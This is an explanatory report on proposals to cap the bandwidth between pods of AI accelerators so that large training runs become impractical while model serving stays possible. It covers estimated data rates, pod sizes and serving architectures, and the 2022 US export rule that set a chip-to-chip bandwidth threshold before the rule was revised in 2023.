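# Software-enforced limits on linking AI chips into large clusters

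## What is a limit on linking AI chips, and who proposed it?

An interconnect limit caps how fast AI chips can exchange data with chips outside their own small group, called a pod, or how many chips can link up at all. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast connections. Running a finished model for users takes far fewer chips working together. Under a speed cap, chips inside a pod communicate at full speed, but data leaving the pod moves much more slowly. If the cap is tight enough, the owner of many pods can still serve a model to the public but would need an impractically long time to train a very large one. Researchers began publishing detailed versions of the idea in early 2024, at first mainly as a way to make chips safer to export and later also as a tool for international agreements on AI.

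The proposal raises two separate questions. The first is whether the cap would prevent large training runs if it stayed in place. If developers learn to train over slow links, even good security won't help much. The second is whether the cap would stay in place, since the machines' owners may well want it gone, and even a well-chosen speed limit would not work if a technician could delete the setting.

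### From chip to cluster

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and Google's TPUs are another kind. A node is one server holding several accelerators, typically four or eight, plus an ordinary processor that runs the operating system. Very fast links, called the scale-up network, connect the accelerators in a node directly to one another. In recent designs, Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects a whole rack, such as the 72 accelerators in the GB200 NVL72.

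Data bound for accelerators in other nodes leaves through a network interface card (NIC), which connects a server to a network, and crosses cables and switches running InfiniBand or Ethernet. This scale-out network joins racks into a cluster, and it is a good deal slower per chip than the links inside a node. According to Nvidia's specifications, each H100, the flagship accelerator it announced in 2022, has 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth over NVLink, or 450 in each direction. In Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, each accelerator has a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes, in each direction. Speed therefore drops about ninefold at the edge of the node, even without an imposed cap. Newer generations have raised these speeds, but the drop remains.

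Frontier training runs use many nodes. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s, and describe data centres then under construction that would house hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

### Why training needs the links and serving users does not

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers run many copies of the model at once and give each copy a different slice of the data. Each copy calculates how every weight should change based on its slice, and this list of changes is called the gradient. The copies then average their gradients, a step called gradient synchronisation, and all apply the same change before starting on the next slice.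 Without synchronisation, the copies drift apart into separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the data.

Gradients strain the network because they contain one number for every weight in the model. At two bytes per number, each copy of a model with 100 billion weights produces 200 gigabytes of gradient per step, and a training run has many steps. A large model also does not fit on one accelerator, so developers split each copy across several chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation. Developers try to keep that traffic on the scale-up network.

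Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The model's weights stay fixed, so copies serving different users don't need to exchange data. Only requests and replies have to cross the edge of a pod, as tokens (fragments of words, a few bytes each). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes a version of the limit in which connections between pods are fast enough for tokens but far too slow for training.

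The size of a pod matters as well as the speed of its connections to chips outside it. A pod has to be big enough to hold a whole copy of the model, or the limit will slow inference as well as training. Since training usually runs across thousands of chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that pods on the order of a hundred chips may be small enough to prevent it. Smaller pods would also hamper inference on especially large models, which some regulators might want despite the objections of most customers.

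Developers train models this way now, but copies of a model don't mathematically have to synchronise at every step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expresses doubt that such limits will stay useful for long, because newer training methods reach similar results while passing much less data between groups of chips.

### Why regulators look at chips at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the wider idea of governing AI through its hardware. The researchers, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, give four reasons why, of the three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute"), they think compute is the one a government can control.

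Compute is detectable. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity, and the paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the size class then used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. (The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.) It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the bandwidth of the links between them. Finally, few companies can make it. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market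 for data-centre GPU design.

Rules on these chips could also leave nearly all other computing unaffected. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

A limit on linking chips targets training because training a frontier model requires a large, expensive machine that is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use finished models too, as they do with most products, but they do not think that would be enough for the most severe risks. Individual copies of a model run on relatively little hardware, thieves can steal the weights, and developers can post them online, so no regulator will find every copy in use.

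The argument has weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. The paper responds that the frontier also advances, so the most capable models should stay in the hands of a few large actors for as long as extra compute keeps producing gains. That seems right, but it does little to address the risk from models that are dangerous at a fixed level of ability, which more people can afford to train every year, or from specialised models that never needed much compute.

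### Why cap the links instead of banning the chips

Governments already restrict AI chips, mostly by refusing to let companies sell them abroad. These restrictions tend to spread to more countries. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Burga traces how American restrictions grew from China and a few other arms-embargoed countries in 2022 to some form of limit on all but 18 countries in January 2025, under a rule that the Commerce Department abandoned a few months later. Smuggling drove much of the growth, because chips banned in one country can be smuggled in through its neighbours unless the ban covers them too. As a result, American firms lose customers, and foreign buyers have a reason to design systems without American parts. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from another think tank, the Center for a New American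 Security (CNAS), also concludes that export controls must be far-reaching to work, which makes them costly. Burga adds that a ban does nothing to limit a chip once it has been smuggled, so the buyer gets the full product.

A cap on linking AI chips restricts their use in large clusters but leaves other uses mostly unaffected, such as running finished models or training small ones inside a single pod. Sastry and colleagues point out that export controls target countries and companies because governments cannot reliably see how exported chips are used; a restriction built into the machine could target specific uses instead.

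The same authors nevertheless rightly call the cap "relatively blunt". It is narrower than a ban but cruder than a rule about what a model can do, because a slow network hinders a harmless large training run just as much as a dangerous one. The cap could also affect work unrelated to frontier AI. It would presumably slow scientific simulations that run across many accelerators, but it would not affect gamers, since no game needs a thousand linked GPUs.

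### Where the proposal came from

In a revision of its export rules for advanced chips, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on technical ways to stop controlled chips from working "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models of concern. Sastry and colleagues quote the request in a footnote.

On 18 January 2024 RAND, the American research organisation, published an 81-page working paper called *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim and three colleagues. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions to exempt items that otherwise fall under export classifications 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The subtitle reads very much like a reply to the Bureau's question. According to RAND's summary, reproduced in Longterm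 Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper discusses two mechanisms for limiting the uses of American-designed chips and examines the attacks that might defeat them.

One of the two was the Fixed Set. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, credit the RAND paper with introducing the concept and describe it as a pre-configured set of AI chips with limited bandwidth to anything outside the set. Its purpose was to allow an exemption, since a government has less reason to forbid the sale of a chip that cannot join a large cluster. The exemption would give the manufacturer back some of the market that a ban would close.

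Four weeks later, on 14 February, Sastry and colleagues presented a similar idea to a wider audience under the heading "compute caps". Heim was an author of both papers. The short passage on compute caps is the first of four examples of how hardware might enforce rules. A pre-authorised number of chips would have unrestricted bandwidth among themselves and drastically limited bandwidth to everything else. Sastry and colleagues leave the size of the limit to further research. They also warn that all such mechanisms are highly speculative, that neither their feasibility nor their robustness has been proven, and that none of them can replace ordinary enforcement.

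The industry's first reaction was skeptical. Nathan Brookwood, an analyst at the consultancy Insight 64, told Dark Reading, in *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024), that chip makers compete on speed and would not welcome anything that slowed their products. He also thought that such constraints would restrict people who obey the law but not the "bad guys". The export exemption addresses the first objection, because a company might accept a slower network on some of its products in return for customers it could not otherwise have. It is less clear whether governments would keep their side of that bargain. O'Gara and colleagues think that regulators might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before rolling back existing controls. Whether Brookwood's second objection holds depends on how hard the cap is to remove.

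### A closed pod or an adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues distinguished two versions of the limit that earlier writers had tended to blur together. They did so after an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

In the fixed-set version, the chips that may link to each other are chosen in advance. The manufacturer or integrator assembles them into a pod, where each chip may link only with the others, and communication outside the pod is severely limited. The limit comes mainly from the membership list, so an owner who buys ten pods cannot combine them into one large cluster.

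The adjustable cap can limit either the number of linked chips or the total bandwidth between them, without a membership list. Each chip carries a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and stops when it reaches the cap. A trusted body such as a regulator can raise the cap for an operator it has authorised. If it lowers the cap again, the chips cut back their connections at the next check.

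The choice between a fixed set of chips and an adjustable cap depends partly on maintenance. Accelerators and network parts in large clusters fail regularly, and replacing them is awkward in a pod with a permanent membership list. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem. An adjustable cap makes it easier to replace parts and to accommodate a customer whose legitimate needs change. But if a regulator can raise the cap remotely, an attacker could try to forge the instruction to raise it. To get around a fixed set, an attacker has to smuggle extra chips into the pod or defeat the component that authenticates its members.

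The literature uses "fixed set" more loosely than this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* applies the term to both a cap on bandwidth and a cap on the number of GPUs, so "interconnect limit" is the safer name for all these limits.

### What "software-enforced" covers

Either version could, in principle, be imposed through hardware. A company can build a chip with slow external links or none, and no later change of settings will speed them up. A data-centre builder can achieve part of the same effect by not laying fast cables between pods, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as physical arrangements of chips. However, adding cables later would remove that limit.

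A software-enforced limit leaves the fast links in place and uses a program to restrict them. The program might be a driver, through which the operating system controls a device, or firmware, the low-level software stored on the accelerator or network card. It might also run on equipment that carries the traffic, either a switch or a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor that can enforce rules independently of the server it sits in. Some of the tools already exist, such as the network devices mentioned by Dark Reading that operators can program in a language called P4 to analyse traffic and reconfigure how routers and switches handle it.

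Software and hardware limits overlap. O'Gara and colleagues call their mechanisms "hardware-enabled" but note that some may need no new chip design, only a firmware or driver update that relies on features chips already have. One such feature is Secure Boot, which checks at start-up that the firmware is genuine. A limit built this way is software that depends on hardware the owner cannot easily alter.

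A software limit would appeal to a government that wants to act quickly, because new chip designs take years to reach the market, while an update could in principle reach machines that are already running. A regulator could also tighten the limit later if training methods changed. Sastry and colleagues note that software is more flexible than hardware, but that others can easily modify it, including the people it is meant to restrain. They add that hardware restrictions stay with the chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it, and are probably harder to tamper with.

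## How tight must the limit be to stop training and still let a model serve users?

The cap has to be below the data rate a pod needs to take part in a large training run and above the rate it needs to serve users. For text, published estimates put the training rate 100,000 to 1.5 million times higher than the serving rate. Most of that gap disappears when the estimates account for training methods that communicate less, and one common way of serving models can generate as much traffic as training does.

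### The two data rates

In ordinary training, each pod sends out its gradient and receives the average at every step, so the traffic in each direction is roughly:

number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ seconds per step

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, apply this to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 1.34 terabytes. They assume a training step takes 10 seconds, so each pod has to send about 134 gigabytes per second and receive the same amount.

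A pod that serves users only has to pass tokens in and out:

tokens per second per chip × number of chips × bytes per token

Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a rack of 72 accelerators needs 1.4 megabytes per second of bandwidth to serve users, if each accelerator handles 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token. Training needs nearly 100,000 times as much.

The throughput figure is already a little low for the best systems. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), written by the developers of the serving software SGLang, reports 26,156 input tokens per second per accelerator for the same family of models. A rack that only read prompts at that speed would take in 3.8 megabytes per second (own arithmetic), which still leaves a roughly 35,000-fold gap.

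In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart did the same calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got a much wider gap. Their pod has 128 H100s and a step takes 6.2 seconds, so training needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For serving, they scaled up Meta's figure of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips, which gives 85 kilobytes per second for the pod. The training figures in the two papers are almost the same, but the other paper's example is later and its chips each handle about 30 times as many tokens, so its serving traffic is much closer to its training traffic.

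### Choosing a number

Scher and Thiergart want the cap to make large training runs about 100 times slower. If developers could only train in the ordinary way, a fairly loose cap would be enough. For DeepSeek-R1, that cap would be about 1.3 gigabytes per second (own arithmetic), roughly a thousand times what the rack needs to serve text.

The proposed caps are much tighter because developers can train with less communication between pods. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could synchronise 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which would cut the traffic for Llama from 131 gigabytes per second to 13.1 megabytes per second. Slowing such a run by a factor of about 100 requires a cap of 125 kilobytes per second (one megabit per second) in each direction, only about 1.5 times the 85 kilobytes per second that their pod needs for serving. They call the numbers illustrative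 and say the adjustment for low-communication training is a large source of error.

That small margin disappears on newer hardware. With the same two assumptions, training DeepSeek-R1 needs 13.4 megabytes per second, so a cap would have to be about 134 kilobytes per second to slow it 100-fold. But the 72-chip rack needs 1.4 megabytes per second to serve text at full speed, and a cap at that level would slow the training run only about ninefold (own arithmetic). Better text compression could restore some of the margin. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could shrink to less than one bit each, although that seems optimistic for prompts that people write themselves.

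Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose project Scher supervised, propose a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes per second). They suggest a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, based on tests with two servers of two accelerators each. Both limits are below their own estimate of what a 72-chip rack needs. They say their thresholds are specific to the test cluster, and a regulator should not copy them to such a rack, which has 36 times as many chips per pod.

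Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that works on verifying how data centres use AI chips, recommends a much looser cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for a 72-chip rack, averaged over a minute. The brief bases this cap on the busiest lawful use of the rack. It allows 5 to 6 megabytes per second for text input, because real requests carry encryption and formatting as well as text. Counting only the tokens gives less than 2. Prompts full of images could need 30 to 60 megabytes per second, and the cap is about twice the top of that range. An AI research tool produced the appendix with these estimates, and the company had not yet built the design, so the figures are a starting point for tests.

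Lucid Computing's design can use a looser cap because it has two other barriers. Each pod has only enough memory to serve today's largest models, and a router sends every request to a random pod, so an operator cannot easily direct training data from one chosen pod to another. The brief also has a narrower aim, which is to stop companies from training models about ten times larger than the current frontier. According to the brief, the training slowdown shrinks proportionally as the cap rises.

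Some legal texts also contain bandwidth figures, but these define which clusters count as large and do not restrict what the clusters do. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that a draft international agreement treats chips as one networked cluster if the bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 100 gigabits per second as part of its test for reporting a cluster. Neither figure would work as a cap. For each speed, the table shows how long DeepSeek-R1's gradient would take to leave a pod, how long its weights, at one byte each, would take to arrive, and how the speed compares with the 1.4 megabytes per second of text traffic (all own arithmetic).

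| Speed in each direction | Source of the figure | Sending one gradient | Loading the weights | Multiple of text traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kB/s | Scher and Thiergart | 124 days | 62 days | 0.09 |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 15.5 days | 7.8 days | 0.7 |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 87 |
| 3.1 GB/s | Draft agreement (registration) | 7 minutes | 3.6 minutes | about 2,200 |
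| 12.5 GB/s | US executive order (reporting) | under 2 minutes | 54 seconds | about 8,700 |

Even at Lucid Computing's speed, a training step that used to take 10 seconds would take three hours. That figure is for ordinary training, but a developer working under a cap would train differently.

### How large the pod has to be

A pod has to hold a whole copy of the model because the parts of a copy exchange so much data, even while serving users. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Operators spread the experts across many accelerators. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for this traffic, which imply that generating one token moves about 11.5 megabytes between accelerators (own arithmetic). If the experts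 were in another pod behind a cap of 1 megabyte per second, each token would take more than 11 seconds.

The size of the smallest workable pod depends on memory. Scher and Thiergart note that eight H100s cannot hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight. Developers now often store weights in fewer bits, which considerably reduces the memory a model needs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, yet LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running it on a single server of H20 accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each.

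A model that fits on one server may still run much more cheaply on a rack. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares a 72-chip rack with a cluster of eight-chip servers and finds that the rack delivers up to 4.4 times the throughput per chip when both generate 125 tokens per second for each user. The servers in that comparison were linked at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. A cap at the edge of each server would remove those links, so the rack's advantage over very small pods may be larger than 4.4 times. Scher and Thiergart suggest around 128 chips for efficient serving.

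Larger pods serve models more efficiently, but they can also train larger models without sending anything past the cap. Lucid Computing's appendix assumes that a 72-chip rack performs 2.88 × 10^17 operations per second in training. At that rate, the rack would need about 110 years for a run of 10^27 operations, which the appendix uses as its frontier example. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 13 months (own arithmetic). According to Ansari, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A single pod could therefore produce a model that European law treats as posing systemic risk, though it would take more than a year.

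Future hardware may change this. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) estimates that electrical links can practically connect only one rack of about 72 to 144 accelerators, but projects that optical links will allow groups of more than 1,152. If each chip worked at the same speed, a pod of that size would finish the 13-month run in 25 days (own arithmetic). If a regulator defined a pod as whatever the manufacturer's fastest links connect, the limit would then weaken with each generation of hardware.

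### Loading the model

A pod needs a model's weights before it can serve the model, and the weights are about as large as a gradient. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading Llama 3.1 405B through their one-megabit-per-second cap would take around 75 days. An operator would face that wait when replacing the model or restarting a pod that had lost its copy.

Their solution is networking equipment with a physical switch that normally holds the pod at low bandwidth but occasionally gives it full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. This would solve the loading problem, but it would also give the pods a regular chance to synchronise, so the length of each full-speed window matters. If a training step takes 10 seconds, pods that could exchange gradients only every 48 hours would have to train separately for about 17,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 or fewer in the experiments that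 Scher and Thiergart discuss. But if the window stayed open for an hour at 400 gigabits per second, the pods could complete nearly 100 steps of ordinary training before it closed (own arithmetic).

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list three other approaches. A verifier could judge the total traffic over a longer period, permit rare bursts, or require the operator to put the weights on a server that the verifier trusts, where someone checks the file before it goes to the pod. Judging by total traffic doesn't help much unless the allowance is large. Their prototype raises an alert above 2 gigabytes per hour, and loading DeepSeek-R1 at that rate would take two weeks. Serving text at full speed would also put the same rack over the allowance, because it moves about 5 gigabytes per hour (own arithmetic). The trusted server is the most careful option, but it requires the developer to let an outsider's machine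 handle the weights, which are its most valuable file.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that weights travel in one direction during loading, whereas training needs traffic both ways. This suggests a simpler arrangement, with a looser cap on incoming data and a tight one on outgoing data. A pod could then load a model in an hour or two but could not send out its own gradient any faster than before. Scher and Thiergart recommend setting separate caps for the two directions, partly because models generate text more slowly than they read it. In their Llama example, the outgoing text needs only 17 kilobytes per second.

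A pod with its own storage could also keep a copy of the weights, so it would not have to download them again after a crash. But Lucid Computing warns that undeclared storage would help someone train a model too large for the pod's main memory, and wants inspectors to check how much storage each pod has.

### Images and video

Text fits easily within the limit because it is compact. Scher and Thiergart worried that images, audio and video might exceed it, and were unsure how to handle them. They suggested keeping many pods text-only and overseeing the others more closely, or compressing the data before it crosses the edge of the pod.

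In small tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, generating video used less bandwidth than generating images, because a short clip takes so long to compute that the network is mostly idle. Image traffic came close to the limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second when the system received one request every two seconds. The researchers find this reassuring, which is reasonable for their cluster, but each of their servers had just two accelerators of a model that Nvidia launched in 2020. If traffic rose in line with the number of chips, a 72-chip rack would peak at about 25 megabytes per second (own arithmetic). Averaging over a minute would smooth the peaks, but newer chips would raise them. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would probably still keep large pods from generating images at full speed, while Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes per second would be high enough.

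Images in prompts also add to incoming data, since users increasingly send screenshots and scanned documents. They account for most of the 30 to 60 megabytes per second in Lucid Computing's worst case. A looser cap on incoming data would accommodate these images too, but it wouldn't help pods that generate images, because those images are outgoing data, which the regulator most wants to restrict.

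### When one group of chips reads and another writes

Many large services no longer fit the argument for the cap, which assumes that only requests and replies have to cross the edge of a pod. To answer a request, a model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill is limited mainly by how fast a chip can calculate, and decode mainly by how fast it can read its memory, so operators get more from their machines by assigning the two stages to different groups of accelerators. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this the dominant approach for large-scale serving, and Zhao and colleagues confirm that DeepSeek uses it in production.

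The first group has to send the second the prompt's key-value cache, a set of numbers that the model stores for every token it processes and uses each time it generates a new one. In DeepSeek-V3, the cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token even after special efforts to shrink it, according to Zhao and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token. The token itself takes two bytes, so DeepSeek-V3's cache is about 35,000 times the size of the text.

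At the 26,156 input tokens per second per accelerator that LMSYS reported, a 72-chip rack that only read prompts would have to send out about 132 gigabytes of cache per second (own arithmetic), close to the 134 gigabytes per second of DeepSeek-R1's gradient traffic. Storing the cache at one byte per number would halve the first figure, but if pods specialise in reading or writing, there would still be practically no difference between training and serving traffic. A slower system has the same problem. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second on each server of eight H100s, or 3.7 gigabytes of cache per second (own arithmetic).

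Users would notice the delay. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates a cache of 0.27 gigabytes for a 4,000-token prompt to DeepSeek-V3, and 0.12 to 0.27 gigabytes for several models from 2026. At 1 megabyte per second, moving a cache of that size would take between two and four and a half minutes before the second group could continue the answer (own arithmetic). The cache for a 64,000-token context on Llama 3.1 70B takes up 21 gigabytes, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), and would take nearly six hours to move.

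Some new models store much less cache data. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured cache traffic from six models on servers with eight H200 accelerators, and it ranged from 0.8 to 60 gigabits per second depending on the model and prompt length. Even the lowest value is about 100 megabytes per second from a single server. Nine such servers have as many accelerators as a 72-chip rack and would together send over 900 megabytes per second (own arithmetic), seven times Lucid Computing's cap and 900 times a cap of 1 megabyte per second. A cap high enough to allow this traffic would also allow a good deal of training.

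Both stages therefore have to run inside the same pod. This is feasible in a rack-sized pod. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* includes tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that split the two stages on such racks. Fitting both stages on a single server would be much harder, which is another reason to avoid very small pods.

A cap costs the operator some flexibility. Each pod has a fixed number of chips to divide between reading and writing, and cannot use chips from other pods when users suddenly send longer prompts. The cap also makes it impractical to put the two stages in separate clusters with different kinds of accelerator. In a case study with an internal Moonshot AI model, that arrangement increased throughput by 54%, but by only about 15% at equal cost. The 15% figure is the better guide to what a cap would take away. That loss seems tolerable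 for a regulator to impose, though operators would probably disagree.

A cap also adds work in long conversations. When a user sends a follow-up message, the service can reuse the cache from earlier turns if it sends the message to chips that still have it. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* describes how several major systems pick the generating chips by how busy they are and send the whole cache across the network at each turn. Under a cap, the service would have to keep each conversation in one pod or process the full text again whenever the conversation moved. Lucid Computing's random router can't keep a conversation in one pod, so its pods would have to reprocess the text at nearly every turn. The brief includes this work in its traffic estimate but leaves the effect on performance to further research.

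Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their tests did not cover optimisations such as caching, or the large clusters that companies use to serve models. Their finding that serving produces little traffic holds when each pod answers requests on its own.

### Research, fine-tuning and simulation

AI companies use many of their chips for experiments, and researchers rarely know in advance how much data an experiment will move. Small experiments would fit inside a pod and run normally, but those that needed several pods would slow down as much as a forbidden training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such work and list this as a gap in their study.

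Whether a pod can fine-tune a model, meaning train a finished model further for a particular task, depends on the model's size. Lucid Computing estimates that training takes 6 to 10 times as much fast memory as serving. A pod that can only just serve a model is therefore too small to fine-tune all its weights, but it could fine-tune a smaller model or use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Copying the result out of the pod would be slow in either case. At 1 megabyte per second, a fine-tuned model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each would take 39 hours, and a LoRA file one-hundredth the size would take 23 minutes (own arithmetic).

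Lucid Computing's design would disrupt research further, because its pods may only answer requests. Engineers could not debug a program interactively on the pod, install software as needed or connect directly to a data store. AI agents that search the web or run code would have to do so through a program outside the pod, which would send back each result as a new request. The company expects this to require only modest changes for ordinary text services, but calls it the most burdensome part of the design for developers.

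A cap would also slow scientific simulations that span several pods. A climate model typically divides the atmosphere into regions and assigns them to different chips, which exchange data about the boundaries at every time step. If the regions are in different pods, the whole simulation waits for the slowest link. Nobody seems to have measured how badly a cap would affect such programs, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin name weather simulation as one of the uses they left out. The results are often large too, and a terabyte would take eleven and a half days to leave the pod at 1 megabyte per second, or a little over two hours at 125 megabytes per second (own arithmetic).

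A regulator could exempt some clusters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher threshold if it could show that its work needed one, and Scher and Thiergart's switch would make the change easy to carry out. But someone could train a large model on an exempt cluster, so the regulator would need another way to check how it was being used. That may be hard to do from the outside. Ansari notes, for example, that power consumption alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. A university with a few hundred accelerators might be small enough to exempt without much worry. A frontier developer that uses a large share of its chips for experiments would be the hardest to accommodate, and it is also the kind of company the limit is meant to restrain.

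## What happened when US export rules capped the speed of links between chips?

For about a year from October 2022, US export rules restricted AI chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. This seems to be the only time a government has limited chip-to-chip bandwidth. Nvidia responded by selling chips with slower links in China, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. By the time DeepSeek published the model, the US government had dropped the bandwidth threshold.

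### The 2022 threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created 3A090 and 4A090, the export categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and the Bureau would refuse most applications. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

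A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. The first was a processing speed of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The second, as quoted in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of at least 600 gigabytes per second, excluding connections to ordinary working memory.

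The bandwidth condition helped separate chips built for large clusters from other fast chips. EIS's *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, as saying that the White House was trying to confine the controls to chips designed to be networked in data centres. A threshold can distinguish those chips from others without being low enough to stop anyone from training a model.

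Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by lowering either number. The Bureau set a stricter test for category 3A991.p, which carried only anti-terrorism controls. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a chip fell into that category if it reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second.

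The threshold also applied to the total across all of a chip's connections, regardless of where the data went, so a designer could have used the whole allowance for links to other servers. Network equipment was exempt too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, confirms in reply to a commenter that a router or switch would not fall under 4A090 even if it met the technical parameters.

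### Nvidia's A800 and H800

Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China. By November 2022 the company was selling a replacement for its A100 accelerator there, called the A800. The A800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that its other main specifications were virtually unchanged.

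Nvidia later did the same with the H100, producing the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the chip's users and cites a Reuters estimate of around 300 gigabytes per second for its links. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek, who had the chips, put the speed at 400, down from 900 on the H100. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit calculations, which matter much more to scientific simulation than to AI.

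Nvidia may have stopped at 400 gigabytes per second because the 600-gigabyte limit also counted a chip's connection to the rest of its server, which left less than 600 for the links between chips. This is more likely than HotHardware's speculation that Nvidia wanted to be able to sell a 500-gigabyte version in China the following year.

According to Arent Fox's summary, the rule covered chips that have the forbidden transfer rate "or are programmable to have" it, so a fast chip slowed only by a setting that the customer could change would still have needed a licence. Nvidia told Reuters, in a statement carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia did not explain in the statement whether it had altered the silicon or locked the speed in firmware.

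The speed limit seems to have held at DeepSeek. The company's engineers had good reason to want faster links and the skill to write some of their communication code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, yet they reported the reduced speed and designed their system to work within it. This is mildly encouraging for limits that manufacturers build in before sale, but it is only one company's account, and someone else may have removed the limit.

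### Why the Bureau dropped the threshold

The revised rule, published in October 2023, removed the bandwidth condition and kept the one for processing. The Bureau now measured processing by total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the values being processed. The old condition of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers corresponds to a score of 4,800, and any chip that scored at least that now fell under 3A090, regardless of the speed of its links. The A800 lost its exemption because it calculated as fast as the A100.

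The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips the 2022 rule did not cover offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It did not name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but Fortune described the new rule as an attempt to end Nvidia's trade in them.

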